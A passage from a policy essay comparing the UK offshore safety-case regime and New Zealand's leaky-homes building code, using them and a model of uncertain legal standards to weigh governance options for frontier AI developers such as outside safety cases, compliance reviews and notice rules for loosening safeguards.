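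Operators submitted safety cases for all 216 existing installations on time. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records that assessors had raised 588 serious queries by March 1995. One company could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. Other companies replaced mooring lines or promised better fire protection along the routes to the lifeboats.

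HSE had accepted 225 safety cases by the end of November 1995 and refused none, according to Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after operators had promised major improvements, so the lack of refusals does not necessarily mean that HSE was lenient. In a small sample, about 10 per cent of its queries led to changes in equipment or management, and operators settled the rest with clearer explanations or more information. HSE believed that operators had also made improvements before submitting their cases, because they knew that someone would check them, but it could not measure this.

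The best early evidence on risk comes from 13 installations, where operators' figures implied that the planned work would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19. Most of this fall of about 70 per cent was on three old platforms. HSE cautioned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. A year later, Baily, an HSE official, credited the fall to the new regime without repeating this caution. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying.

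Evidence on later leaks is mixed. Acheampong and colleagues found a significant decline in leaks between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of each installation. Energy Voice reported an average fall of 3.2 per cent a year. But the study begins after the new regime did, so it can't show that leaks fell faster than they would have under the old rules. In 2018, an HSE manager told Offshore Technology that the largest leaks, the kind that destroyed Piper Alpha, were "not showing any discernible reduction". HSE warned the industry that it had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years (Duckett, *Offshore industry has come “perilously close to disaster”, warns HSE*).

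### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's new building code came into force in January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the code set out how a building should perform instead of how to build it, and that the government hoped this would encourage innovation.

Builders began building Mediterranean-style houses with continuous outer cladding, no drainage gap behind it and untreated timber frames. The industry had adopted these features separately and for different reasons, without good evidence of how they would work together in a wet climate. Water got through the cladding and the frames rotted. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that repairing 42,000 homes would cost NZ$11.3 billion. The number of affected homes was uncertain, with estimates ranging from 22,000 to 89,000.

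Builders, architects and the authorities that approved the buildings, mostly local councils, shared legal liability. But *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that councils bore most of it because many of the building and architecture companies had closed by the time the damage appeared. Homeowners still lost the most. Under the policy at the time, they would pay 69 per cent of the repair costs, councils 25 per cent, other parties 4 per cent and the government 2 per cent, according to the Otago Daily Times' *$11.3b needed to fix leaky homes*. About 9,000 homes had already passed the ten-year limit for legal claims.

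Even so, the code may have been worth having. Zuccollo and Hensen cite Layton's rough estimate that the leaks had a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms. The code would have offset this if it had raised productivity by 1.8 per cent a year. This defence would be much weaker for AI, because later productivity gains can't undo a catastrophe the way repairs can fix a leaky house.

In 2004, New Zealand replaced the regime with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as "still performance-based but more conservative". Homes built after further changes in 2006 appeared to fail much less often, but they had also had less time to rot.

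### Why the results differed

The wording was broad in both countries, so it can't explain the difference. May (2004) argues in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that this kind of regulation depends on the wider system around it.

HSE hired specialists to question each operator's reasoning. In New Zealand, weak council inspections helped cause the leaks, and Layton suggests that councils lacked the expertise for the job. Australia's nursing home inspectors also needed training and time to apply broad standards well.

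Regulators in both countries could refuse approval, but this power is of little use to an inspector who doesn't recognise the danger. After Piper Alpha, HSE's inspectors knew what to look for. They also had only a few hundred installations to assess, while councils had tens of thousands of houses.

An oil company that failed to satisfy HSE would lose income immediately, before anyone was hurt, but a New Zealand builder could sell a house, close the company and never pay for the damage. The damage also took years to show, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback from local authorities and unclear responsibility for analysing failures.

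Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. British oil companies had also just seen 167 people die, so they might have spent heavily on safety under almost any new law.

Like the offshore industry, AI has few companies, so it is practical for specialists to examine each one closely. But an AI developer could not pay for the harm from a global catastrophe, just as a building company that has closed could not pay for a rotten house. The power to stop a release therefore matters more for AI than the threat of damages afterwards.

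### When companies can't tell what a standard requires

A company that faces a broad standard has to guess what an outside judge will demand. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead the company to do more or less than it should. They followed it with a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

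A careless company may go unpunished, which weakens its reason to be careful. But a little extra care also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can push it to do more than necessary.

In their model, a company chooses a level of risk, *x*. The harm it expects to cause is *L*(*x*), and *F*(*x*) is the chance that a court will make it pay for all of that harm. Let *x*\* be the level of risk that is best for society as a whole. At that point, the company's incentive to take a little more risk is

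[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) *L*(*x*\*)

Here *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of paying rise with risk. The first term is the extra harm the company expects not to pay for. The second is the cost of being more likely to pay for all the harm. The company takes too much risk if the first term is larger and is too careful if the second is larger. This can happen even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

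An invented example with a fixed penalty shows how large the effect can be. A company must pay 100 if it spends less on safety than a judge later says it should have. It doesn't know the required level in advance, but believes that it follows a bell curve centred on 50. It chooses the amount *s* that minimises its spending plus its expected penalty:

*s* + 100 × P(required level > *s*)

If the standard deviation is 10 and the company is spending about 50, an extra unit of spending cuts the expected penalty by about 4 units. The company stops at about 67, where another unit would cost more than it saves, and has a 5 per cent chance of a penalty. If the standard deviation is 40, an extra unit always cuts the expected penalty by less than 1, so the company spends nothing and accepts an 89 per cent chance of a penalty.

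The table shows how much the company spends with different penalties.

| Penalty | Required level is exactly 50 | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 70 | 97 |

With a penalty of 30, exact wording doesn't help because it is cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply. With a penalty of 200, a very vague standard makes the company spend almost twice as much as an exact one would. Vague wording can therefore increase safety spending, but only if a judge other than the company can impose a heavy penalty. A developer that interprets its own voluntary framework is closer to the case with a penalty of 30, as is one mainly worried about SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

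The example assumes that the company cares only about its average costs. Calfee and Craswell show that a company will be more cautious if it dislikes risk. A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, takes a different approach and concludes that less uncertainty tends to make companies comply more.

### Fixed dates and named decision-makers

AI developers could keep much of the freedom they want over tests and safeguards if they committed to an exact procedure for choosing them. The simplest procedure sets dates and names the people who decide. Anthropic does both for its Risk Reports, and Google DeepMind sets a deadline for reviewing its framework.

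A deadline for a report suits immature science because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular test. It also takes no expertise to enforce, since anyone can see that a report is late.

A report can meet its deadline and still be bad. A deadline that is too short can also do harm, as Anthropic found with its quarterly tests. The named decision-maker who has to answer for a release may also profit from it, so developers could require a second signature from someone with no financial interest in the model, such as a trustee or an outside director.

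### Safety cases judged by outsiders

A safety case lets a developer choose its own methods, which addresses the concerns about box-ticking and immature science. It also makes gaming harder, because an assessor can question a favourable test result or ask for evidence that the developer left out. Google DeepMind already uses safety cases but judges them internally, whereas under the British offshore regime someone outside the company judges them.

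Outside reviewers can use judgment and still treat some requirements as non-negotiable. Barrell rejected a suggestion from some people in the oil industry that HSE should have no minimum standards and settle each case on its merits. An AI regulator could likewise let developers argue for their own safeguards while insisting on a few fixed minimums, such as a test by outsiders before release.

Timing is harder to get right. HSE complained that some companies submitted safety cases for new installations too late for its comments to affect the design. The companies had understandably waited until they could describe the design in detail, but by then it was expensive to change. An AI regulator that first sees a safety case a week before launch would have the same problem. To avoid this, it could ask for an outline before training begins and a full case before release.

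A safety case can also turn into paperwork. Baily reported that oil companies relied heavily on consultants to write their safety cases and that offshore workers often found it hard to connect them with their daily work. The Nimrod's safety case missed deadly faults despite having an independent adviser. Assessors have to be willing to look for dangers that aren't in the document.

No AI regulator yet has a record of accepting and refusing safety cases, so nobody knows how well one would judge them. Regulators may struggle to hire enough specialists, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

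### Third-party compliance reviews

A developer can hire an independent reviewer to check whether it has followed its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this compliance review from a review of whether the framework is good enough. A developer could pass a compliance review by following a very weak framework.

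Compliance reviews leave a developer free to write its own framework, which matters while the science is changing. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues expect the reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit. Some employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

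Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews could become "mere box-ticking exercises" if the commitments are vague enough to cover almost anything a company does.

One proposal is for developers to turn optional clauses into conditional ones. For example, Anthropic had said that it "may" ask outside experts for advice before making its final decisions. It could instead state when it must ask. A reviewer could also translate the framework into a detailed list of internal checks. The public text could then stay broad, but if the list stays private, outsiders won't know what the developer had to do to pass.

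Homewood and colleagues suggest combining two kinds of reviewer. Large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but have little experience with advanced AI, while specialists such as METR understand advanced AI but have little experience with compliance reviews. Either kind may be reluctant to upset a company that pays its fees.

Reviewers also need access to sensitive information, which creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend tracking what reviewers read and limiting each person's access.

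Karnofsky has cautioned that outside review is high-stakes and largely untried. If a developer needs a reviewer's approval, a mistaken reviewer could delay a safe model or give false confidence in a dangerous one. This is a good reason to start with trials, as Anthropic has done, but the trials should have an end date. Otherwise, a developer could call the practice untried indefinitely.

A trial could start with a modest review whose findings don't delay a release. Homewood and colleagues describe options ranging from a public note that a review took place, to a summary published each year, to a delay to some releases until the developer complies in key areas. The delay gives the reviewer something closer to HSE's power to refuse. Without it, a company can receive a critical review and release the model anyway.

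### Making promises harder to loosen than to tighten

A developer should be able to adopt a better safeguard immediately, but it doesn't need to be able to weaken one as quickly. Its framework could therefore let staff tighten safeguards at once while requiring, say, 60 days' public notice and written reasons before loosening them.

A 60-day notice rule would be compatible with the argument that flexibility speeds up improvements, and it would also expose changes made just before a launch. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to either announce its May 2025 change to ASL-3 security by late March, meet the old standard, or delay the release of Claude Opus 4.

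OpenAI's clause on rivals comes closest to this approach, since it requires a public statement when the company lowers its safeguards. SB 53's disclosure rule treats tightening and loosening alike. Neither that rule nor Anthropic's policy gives outsiders time to object before a change is made.

It can be hard to tell whether a change loosens a framework, as with Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of its threshold for new weapons. A developer could treat every unclear change as a loosening, which would remove any reason to bundle a weaker safeguard with a stronger one.

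The rule could also discourage developers from adopting a safeguard that might turn out to be useless. They could avoid this problem by announcing an end date when they introduce an experimental safeguard, so that letting it expire would not count as a loosening. If a safeguard proved dangerous, the developer would need to be able to remove it at once and explain why afterwards.

Advance notice does little if nobody can act on it. Employees and customers might object, and a board might reconsider, but a determined company could wait 60 days and proceed anyway. Requiring approval from a regulator or an independent trust would be a stronger check, but it would be slower.

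### Principles that harden into rules

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with principles and tightening them into rules. They accept the argument about immature science but treat it as temporary. They think some requirements could already be rules, and they want governments to build up expert staff urgently.

Their plan assumes that developers can handle uncertainty about what regulators expect. Calfee and Craswell's result suggests that this depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is small, a developer might respond to the uncertainty by doing nothing.

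The European Union is the clearest current example. Its AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models broad duties to test those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, describes in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act.

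The Code leaves much of the content to each company, which writes its own safety framework and defines its own risk tiers. The procedural requirements are more exact. The company must give the framework to the AI Office, review it regularly and submit a report on each new model that the safety rules cover. The European Commission can also fine developers and restrict a model's sale, so developers are not the only judges of whether they have complied.

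But a developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept its report before releasing a model. In this respect, the European system is closer to the rules Britain had for onshore chemical plants in 1992 than to its offshore regime. An exact procedure also doesn't guarantee precise commitments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet the Code, is loosely worded.

Principles may also never become specific rules. Developers have an interest in keeping them broad, and regulators may put off a difficult decision until something goes wrong. New Zealand, for example, tightened its building rules only after thousands of houses had begun to rot. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a date on which a fallback rule takes effect unless the regulator has written a better one. The fallback might be crude, but the regulator and the companies would have a reason to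 improve on it before that date.
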